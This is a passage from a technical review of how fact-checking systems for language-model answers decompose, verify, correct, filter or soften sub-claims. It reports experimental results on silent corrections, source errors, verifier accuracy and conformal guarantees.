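*FARCA* (2026), a method for training models to be more accurate, avoids this conflict by having its decomposer write a self-contained sub-claim and attach the exact words it came from in the original sentence. A program could then check that those words appear in the answer and that the sub-claim contains the same numbers. *FARCA* uses the copied words to direct rewards during training, so whether they help against silent correction is untested.

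### Evidence about the wrong thing or the wrong year

Correcting a generated premise can make a true premise false, though it doesn't hide a mistake in the answer. This can happen when a search retrieves evidence about something else with a similar name. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests a system that applies an expert's edit to every related entry in a knowledge base. Of the 159 edits that led to a search, only six retrieved wrong entries, but those six retrieved 139 of them because the search matched parts of drug names. An edit about tretinoin, for example, also retrieved isotretinoin, a different drug. The language model then rewrote 115 descriptions that were already correct. A later step meant to skip unsuitable changes caught the problem for only one of the six edits. A search for Niger that also matched Nigeria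 could cause the same kind of error in premises about countries.

A correction can also create an error when the evidence is about the right country but the wrong year. Suppose an answer correctly states that Poland had more inhabitants than Canada in 2001, and a generated premise gives Canada 31 million. If the corrector ignores the date in the question and replaces that figure with the latest one, 41.8 million, the premises contradict a correct answer. The same edit was right in the earlier example because that question was about the present day.

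Poor retrieval can make corrections worse when they require several facts. In *CECOR*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to correct false claims and had GPT-4o mini score the results from 0 to 1. When one model used search results instead of the right evidence, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.45 on one set of multi-step claims and from 0.74 to 0.48 on another. On simpler claims, however, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.78.

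### When a corrected premise no longer supports a true answer

Suppose a model correctly answers that Norway takes part in the EU's single market. It supports this with two premises:

- Norway is a member of the EU.
- Every EU member takes part in the single market.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. Once the corrector changes that premise to "Norway is not a member of the EU", the premises no longer entail the answer. The answer is still true, because Norway takes part through the European Economic Area. A checker that rejects every answer without a proof would therefore falsely reject this one, which it would not have done if the false premise had been left alone. It should instead leave the answer undecided and ask the model for another argument.

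Letting the model answer again, as Verify-and-Edit does, avoids the need for a formal proof, but the model may not use the corrected reasoning. Han and colleagues found that some models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, often changed their position in the reasoning but not in the final answer. A model that did this would keep its true answer to the question about the single market, but also its false answer to the question about Norway's vote in the Council. In both cases, an entailment check would find that the corrected premises do not support the answer.

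### Corrections that are true but don't help

The simplest way to correct "Canada has 31 million inhabitants" is to write "Canada does not have 31 million inhabitants". The new premise is true, but it doesn't help decide whether Canada has more people than Poland. Neither does "Canada has at least 31 million inhabitants", which any current source would support.

A system that revises a claim until the verifier accepts it may end up with this kind of weak statement. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports on such a system, whose revisions ended with no refuted claims in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the configuration. But in 11 of 160 audited cases, the original claim was medically defensible and only missing from the guidelines, and the system typically weakened it until the verifier accepted it. This is fairly safe for a patient,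 but the answer loses information, and in an argument the conclusion may depend on the lost detail.

Some edits change the wording but leave the claim false. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the false claim is that José Echegaray had a narrower range of professions than the writer Graham Swift. Echegaray was an engineer and mathematician, among other things. GPT-4o mini changed "narrower" to "wider" but also inserted "not", so the two edits cancelled out.

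Scores based on shared wording can't detect such failures. On the same dataset, leaving every false claim unchanged scored 63 out of 100 on SARI, a common measure of editing quality, while GPT-4o mini's corrections scored at most 59. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the unchanged claims scored 0.05 and its own corrections scored 0.64 to 0.75. Two other models used as judges gave the same ranking, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a possible bias in GPT-4o mini toward its own output.

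### When the source is wrong

A premise can match its source perfectly and still be false if the source contains an error. Wikipedia's table for the French title Duke of Châtellerault says the title was created in 1492, but the article text gives 1515. The first duke was born in 1492. A corrector that checked only the table would replace 1515 with 1492 and treat the result as supported.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce a wider search for contradictions. The researchers sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia, and their system, CLAIRE, marked 44 as possibly contradicting something elsewhere in it. They confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The 3.3% is a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

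The 3.3% estimates how many facts are contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia, not how many are false. The sampled fact may be the correct one of a contradictory pair, and errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts aren't counted. Still, the rate limits how far a checker can trust the first page it finds. If an argument has three premises that each rely on a typical Wikipedia fact, and contradictions are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of those facts is contradicted.

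Semnani and colleagues found similar problems in datasets for testing fact-checkers. In FEVEROUS, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported contradict other Wikipedia content, so the right label depends on which page the checker reads. In AmbigQA, a question-answering dataset, 4.0% of the answers also contradict other Wikipedia content.

In a separate collection of 331 contradicted facts, 55% of the contradictions involved numbers, and 23% involved numbers that differed by one, often years. An error of one year rarely matters in an argument about population size, but it can reverse a conclusion about who held an office on a given date.

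Checking whether several websites agree doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may have copied the same mistake. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for passages that the EU had officially corrected in its laws. Web pages still reproduced the faulty version for at least 124 of 1,764 corrections, or 7.0%, and 91% of these cases were outside EU websites. For Internet technical standards, the figure was 60 of 2,321, or 2.6%. A recent page can contain one of these old errors, so a page's date doesn't reliably show whether its facts are current.

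### How well do fact-checkers judge the evidence?

A corrector usually rewrites a premise because a verifier has refuted it, so its edits depend on the verifier's accuracy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) tested six models on 1,738 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions, which were based on misleading information on Japanese social media. People had labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The table gives the models' macro-F1 scores.

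| Evidence supplied with the claim | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A longer extract from the same page | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Even the two commercial models made many mistakes when they had the deciding passage. With the longer extract, between a quarter and a third of all verdicts were wrong. Having to choose among several pages made most of the open models even less accurate but made almost no difference to the commercial ones. Stronger models have come out since, so current error rates may be lower.

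All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary details. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the details. The gap was statistically significant for only three models. Mistakes in the direct answer are also the most likely to mislead the reader.

All four open models were much worse at verifying claims when they were also shown the question and the whole answer. LLM-jp-4, for example, labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw only the claim and the deciding passage, but 93% with the full answer, even though it was instructed to use the answer only to interpret references. The commercial models changed much less. DnDScore, which also shows the verifier the surrounding text, may therefore be risky with a weak verifier.

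The harm from automatic correction also depends on how many premises are false. Suppose a verifier refutes 80% of false premises and wrongly refutes 10% of true ones. If 20 of 100 premises are false, it refutes 16 false premises and 8 true ones, so a third of the rewrites are unnecessary. If only 5 are false, it refutes 4 false premises and 9 or 10 true ones, so about 70% of the rewrites are unnecessary.

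The medical system produced similar errors. In 15 of the 160 audited cases, the verifier refuted a correct claim and the system rewrote it into an error. After all revisions, 76 refuted claims remained in the final answers, and 27 of them (36%) had always been correct. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* points out that scoring only the initial answers would miss this damage.

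### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

A more careful editing procedure can reduce unnecessary edits. *CLFEC* (2026) measures how often models edit Chinese professional texts that contain no errors. With retrieved evidence, DeepSeek-V3.2 made more than one edit per 100 characters. Running the same model as an agent cut this by about 64%, to 0.39, which is still more than the 0.33 edits per 100 characters needed in texts with real factual errors. The measure counts changes to language as well as to facts, so it doesn't show how many true statements became false.

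Some indirect evidence supports keeping the original material beside the correction. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models received corrections to earlier work in arithmetic and logic, some of them misleading. When the models could see the original source again, they recovered the right value even if the correction blamed the wrong step. Two frontier models also rejected a confidently stated wrong value in every trial. With only an incomplete record of the earlier work, they mostly declined to answer. These problems could be solved again from the source, but a stored copy of "Canada has 31 million inhabitants" doesn't reveal the current population. For factual premises, a checker should therefore keep the evidence as well as the original wording, so that it could undo a bad correction. Researchers don't seem to have tested this on generated premises.

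Storing dates has produced mixed results. Niwa and colleagues told six models the date on which the evidence for each claim was collected. Macro-F1 rose for some models and fell for others, by up to 0.06, and the change was significant for only three. A program that compares dates by a fixed rule might do better than a model given them in a prompt, but they didn't test one.

A checker can also restrict its sources. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, news organisations and companies. Almost every claim had at least one page to consult, but 29% lacked enough evidence for a verdict. The researchers didn't compare this with an unrestricted search, so the restriction's effect on accuracy is unknown.

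Leaving a premise undecided when sources conflict would prevent the mistake about the Duke of Châtellerault, provided the checker kept searching after finding the table. Abstaining seemed less harmful than a wrong label in the earlier study of Twitter rumours. But the checker first has to recognise the conflict, and CLAIRE's AUROC on the test set was only 75.1, compared with 50 for guessing. It confused people with the same name, treated rounded figures as contradictions and compared facts from different years. Such false alarms would leave some sound premises undecided. CLAIRE worked better as an aid to people: eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with it than with their usual tools. Semnani and colleagues did not test whether abstaining on conflicting evidence improves the verdict on an answer.

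## Can false sub-claims be prevented or contained instead?

Correcting a false premise takes a search, a verdict and a rewrite, and any of these steps can fail. A checker can instead try to keep false facts out of sub-claims, limit the harm by removing or weakening doubtful ones, or judge the answer without splitting it.

### Retrieving evidence before decomposing

A decomposer that has already read some evidence needs to recall fewer facts. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one passage. One question is which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A passage about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another passage gives her post. The question doesn't name Temple, so a verifier that has only the question can't easily recognise the second passage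 as relevant.

Kumar used 500 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset that supplies 20 paragraphs with each question and marks the ones that support each step. For steps after the first, a program turned the question into a statement that left the answer open, such as "a person directed Inception". An NLI model scored how strongly each paragraph entailed the statement. AUC (AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1) measures how often the right paragraph outscores a wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5.

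| Question behind the statement | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original question | 0.546 |
| A model's sub-question, written without retrieval | 0.533 |
| A model's sub-question, written after reading one retrieved paragraph | 0.637 |
| The sub-question supplied with the dataset | 0.840 |

A decomposer that hasn't seen the passage about the film must either describe the actress vaguely or guess her name. A wrong guess would make the verifier search for the wrong person, so an ungrounded decomposition can be worse than none. However, the gap between 0.533 and 0.546 is well within the margin of error, so the result shows that decomposing without evidence didn't help, but it doesn't show that it did harm. Kumar also didn't count how many sub-questions contained false facts.

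The 0.840 is an upper limit, because those sub-questions already included the correct answers to earlier steps. For the model's sub-questions, the benefit depended on whether the retrieved paragraph was relevant, with an AUC of 0.661 when it was and 0.546 when it wasn't. The benefit also disappeared on longer questions, where AUC fell from 0.710 for two steps to about 0.56 for three or four. The prompt asked for a single follow-up question, which isn't enough for a longer chain. Kumar suggests writing the sub-questions one at a time but didn't test this.

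Kumar also did not test whether better sub-questions lead to better final answers. A related experiment on HotpotQA is a reason not to assume that they do. Scoring paragraphs in pairs instead of singly raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.811, but the top-scoring pair was the right one only 44% of the time. Answers based on that pair were no more accurate than answers based on all the retrieved paragraphs.

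Retrieving evidence first works for generated premises but is risky for extracted sub-claims, because a decomposer that had just read the right figure would be more likely to silently correct the answer while restating it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) withholds the retrieved text from its decomposer so that the evidence can't influence the restatement.

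### Taking premises from a fixed collection

A stricter approach takes all the basic premises from an existing collection instead of letting the model write them. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, built entailment trees from a collection of about 11,000 short science statements. Their system searches the collection for statements relevant to the hypothesis, selects a few and writes the conclusion that follows from them. It then uses this conclusion in its next search, and repeats these steps until it reaches the hypothesis.

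The model still writes the intermediate conclusions, which can be false. But any inference from true premises to a false conclusion is invalid, and an entailment check is designed to catch invalid inferences.

However, many arguments then become hard to build. With up to 25 statements per question, the best version of the search found every necessary premise for only 44.7% of the test questions. Allowing more statements raised this to 51.5%. The finished tree matched the reference tree for 11.5% of questions, compared with 2.9% for an earlier system with a much larger model. This comparison is strict because it counts a valid tree as wrong if it differs from the reference.

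In most of these failures, the search missed statements that were in the collection, which includes those the annotators added for the reference trees. For example, one hypothesis is that an astronaut needs the oxygen in a spacesuit backpack to breathe. Its tree requires the premise "a human is a kind of animal", which shares almost no words with the hypothesis. The collection would also lack facts needed for questions outside its subject.

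The method therefore works best for narrow subjects with good records. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which checks financial claims against filed company data and uses a solver for the logic and arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) applies a similar restriction to ordinary text. Its method accepts a supporting passage only if the passage appears word for word in the evidence and entails the whole claim. A copied passage can't contain a fact the model invented, although it can repeat an error in the source.

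### Removing assumptions from questions

A decomposer that writes questions instead of statements can avoid assuming unchecked facts. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. The obvious question, "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", assumes that one did, but the first Oscars were awarded in 1929. The paper's method replaces it with three questions: whether there was an Oscar that year, whether a Bollywood film won it if so, and which film that was.

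A reasoning model then judges the claim using supplied evidence, with the questions as a guide. Roy Dipta and Ferraro tried three versions of the instructions for this step, and the table gives the average balanced accuracy across them. BioNLI contains biomedical claims, and WiCE contains claims from Wikipedia.

| Test set and model | No questions | Ordinary questions | Assumptions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
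| BioNLI, QwQ-32B | 74.6 | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| BioNLI, 300 claims, o4-mini | 71.2 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| WiCE, QwQ-32B | 76.8 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| WiCE, o4-mini | 80.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

In three of the four rows, nearly all the improvement comes from using questions at all. Removing the assumptions clearly helped only o4-mini on BioNLI. This is weaker than the paper's statement that the method improves performance in all settings.

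One reason may be that the rewriting was incomplete. Roy Dipta and Ferraro didn't check by hand whether the new questions were free of assumptions, and one of their examples still contains one. In that example, about a drug's effect on the release of the enzyme renin, the rewritten list asks whether renin release is reduced, but it also keeps the original question about what caused "the reduction".

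The researchers also tried having a model answer the questions before the final verdict. This lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. They suspect that errors in the answers misled the final judge, which would make the answers another source of false premises.

### Dropping uncertain sub-claims

*Conformal filtering* removes sub-claims with low scores and uses labelled examples to decide how low is too low. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to answers that models wrote after several rounds of retrieval. The procedure has five steps:

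1. Split each answer in a calibration set into sub-claims and score them.
2. Label each sub-claim as supported or unsupported.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves only supported sub-claims.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and choose the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new answer, remove every sub-claim that scores below the chosen threshold.

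Suppose an answer has three sub-claims with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the one at 0.6 is false. To remove the false sub-claim, the threshold for this answer must be just above 0.6, which also removes the true sub-claim at 0.5.

Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time. The formula selects the 28th of the 30 thresholds for a 90% target and the highest for a 95% target. At 95%, a single answer with a high-scoring false sub-claim can therefore set a very strict threshold for every new answer, which may explain much of the loss in the last column below. The ranges cover two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, on three sets of 60 questions.

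| | No filtering | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported sub-claim left | 56–76% | 89–91% | 96–97% |
| Sub-claims kept | All | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with anything left | All | 32–78% | 10–51% |

The method roughly achieves its targets, but partly by deleting whole answers. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported sub-claims. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, only 10% of answers had anything left at the 95% target, and 72% of those were fully supported.

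The scores may also be part of the problem. Rehman and Yeh score a sub-claim by multiplying its similarity to a retrieved document by that document's similarity to the question. A page explaining why Norway is not in the EU would be very similar to the false claim that it is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, 2026) found that small entailment models scored sub-claims at least as well as language models prompted for a confidence score, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

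### What does the guarantee cover?

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the remaining sub-claims are supported. It assumes the labels are correct and the calibration questions and new questions are *exchangeable*, which roughly means they come from the same mix. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote the answers also labelled the sub-claims, with access to the reference answers and the evidence. If it labels false sub-claims as supported, the guarantee no longer limits the number of false ones. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the calibration questions.

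Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average over all questions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that it may not hold for every topic or type of question. For example, if 80% of the questions were about biographies and the rest were comparisons between countries, a checker could meet a 90% target by succeeding on 98% of the biographies and 58% of the comparisons.

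If the same decomposer splits the calibration answers and the new ones, the guarantee's permitted error rate includes the false facts it invents, because they also appear in the calibration set and raise the threshold. The error rate doesn't include silent corrections, where the decomposer turns an error in the answer into a true sub-claim. That sub-claim can pass the filter, and the guarantee applies only to the filtered text, not to the original answer.

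Omissions aren't covered either. *SoK* notes that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead a reader who infers more than it states. For example, a filter might keep the true sub-claim that Norway applied to join the EU but drop the one that voters rejected membership.

Suppose the guarantee ensures that, in at least 90% of arguments, every generated premise that survives the filter is true. If the entailment check makes no mistakes, the checker will accept a false conclusion in at most 10% of all arguments. But if it accepts only 20% of arguments, up to half of those could have a false conclusion. Strict filtering makes this more likely to matter, because many arguments will lose a premise they need and be rejected.

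### Making uncertain sub-claims less specific

A checker can also make a doubtful premise vaguer instead of deleting it. "Canada has tens of millions of inhabitants" is true whether the model's figure is 31 million or 41 million. The vaguer premise is enough to show that Canada has more people than Norway, which has fewer than six million, but not that it has more than Poland.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed a method for choosing how vague to be:

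1. A model answers a question 100 times, and the method groups answers with the same meaning.
2. It starts with the most common answer and gradually adds the answers closest to it. If the most common answer to when Brexit happened is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common.
3. For each of these growing sets, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the others.
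4. Labelled questions determine how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the claims range from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, the claims met their accuracy targets on new questions. The permitted error rates on SimpleQA were high, between 55% and 95%, because its questions are very hard for Llama 3 8B, the small model used. When simply told to be less specific, this model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", and its accuracy didn't match the requested level.

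The guarantee is that the average error rate stays below the limit with high probability over the choice of calibration questions. Like conformal filtering, it assumes that the new questions resemble the calibration questions and that the grading is correct. It covers mistakes GPT-4o makes when rewriting, because the calibration step tests the rewritten claims. It doesn't cover a decomposer's mistakes, because both datasets consist of short answers that don't need splitting.

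Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to sub-claims from biographies, using a smaller model they had trained on the rewritten claims. The model made the sub-claims more accurate on average, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to this test. Its rewrites could also become useless. At moderate confidence, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994". At higher confidence, it wrote that he was born on a day that isn't a common birthdate, which gives the reader almost no information and has no clear basis in the original.

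A later method in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) also makes uncertain parts of a long text vaguer, using a confidence threshold to trade detail for reliability. According to *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), this can work better than removing claims. But making an extracted sub-claim vaguer can hide a mistake in the answer, just as silently correcting it does. If the answer said Poland has 47 million inhabitants and the sub-claim became "Poland has tens of millions of inhabitants", the verifier would accept it.

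### When is it better not to decompose?

Checking the whole answer at once avoids false sub-claims because none are generated. *MiniCheck* made an early case for this. The researchers tested GPT-4 and seven specialised fact-checking models with and without splitting. Splitting changed average balanced accuracy by between −3.3 and +1.2 points, and lowered it by 1.4 points for the best of their own models. Most of the texts were single sentences with two to four facts, and the evidence was already supplied. The researchers note that splitting may still be necessary to find the right evidence, even if the entailment check doesn't need it. Splitting can also show which part of an answer is wrong.

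*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) reports a newer test with four stronger models. The models compared answers with a reference answer, either by splitting each answer into claims or by judging it whole. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 400 answers from each dataset.

| Judge | TruthfulQA, split | TruthfulQA, whole | ASQA, split | ASQA, whole |
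|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 56.5 | 72.0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 71.5 | 81.0 |

The two datasets test for different faults. The bad answers from TruthfulQA are mostly common misconceptions. On these, splitting the answer into claims worked as well as judging it whole or slightly better, and the gain was statistically significant for Gemini and Sonnet. The bad answers from ASQA are incomplete but not necessarily false. A list of the claims in an answer doesn't include what is missing, so judges that split the answer often accepted a partial answer as complete. When Zhang had three of the models split the reference answer instead and look for each part in the answer being judged, they were right 87% to 98% of the time on ASQA.

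The ASQA result is therefore a reason not to rely on splitting to find omissions, but it provides little evidence about false facts. It also depends on a strict standard of completeness. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand with a looser standard, splitting performed slightly better for every judge.

Zhang's setup also protects the judge from bad sub-claims. The judge splits the answer and gives its verdict in a single response, with the full answer in the prompt, so it can ignore a sub-claim that misstates the answer. A separate verifier that receives only the sub-claims can't do this. Keeping the original answer in the prompt may therefore prevent some of the errors that bad sub-claims cause, although the weaker verifiers in Niwa and colleagues' study became much too lenient when they were given the whole answer.

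Judging an answer as a whole works only if the verifier has all the necessary evidence at once. In one of Kumar's tests on HotpotQA, the NLI model gave correct statements an average entailment probability of 0.10 when given one of the two necessary paragraphs, and 0.56 when given both. Likewise, the verifier might need a list of EU members and a page about voting in the Council together to settle the question about Norway's vote.

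So there is little reason to split a short answer into sub-claims when good evidence is already available. Long answers are harder to judge whole, but splitting them didn't help GPT-4o mini tell right answers from wrong ones in Hu and colleagues' tests.
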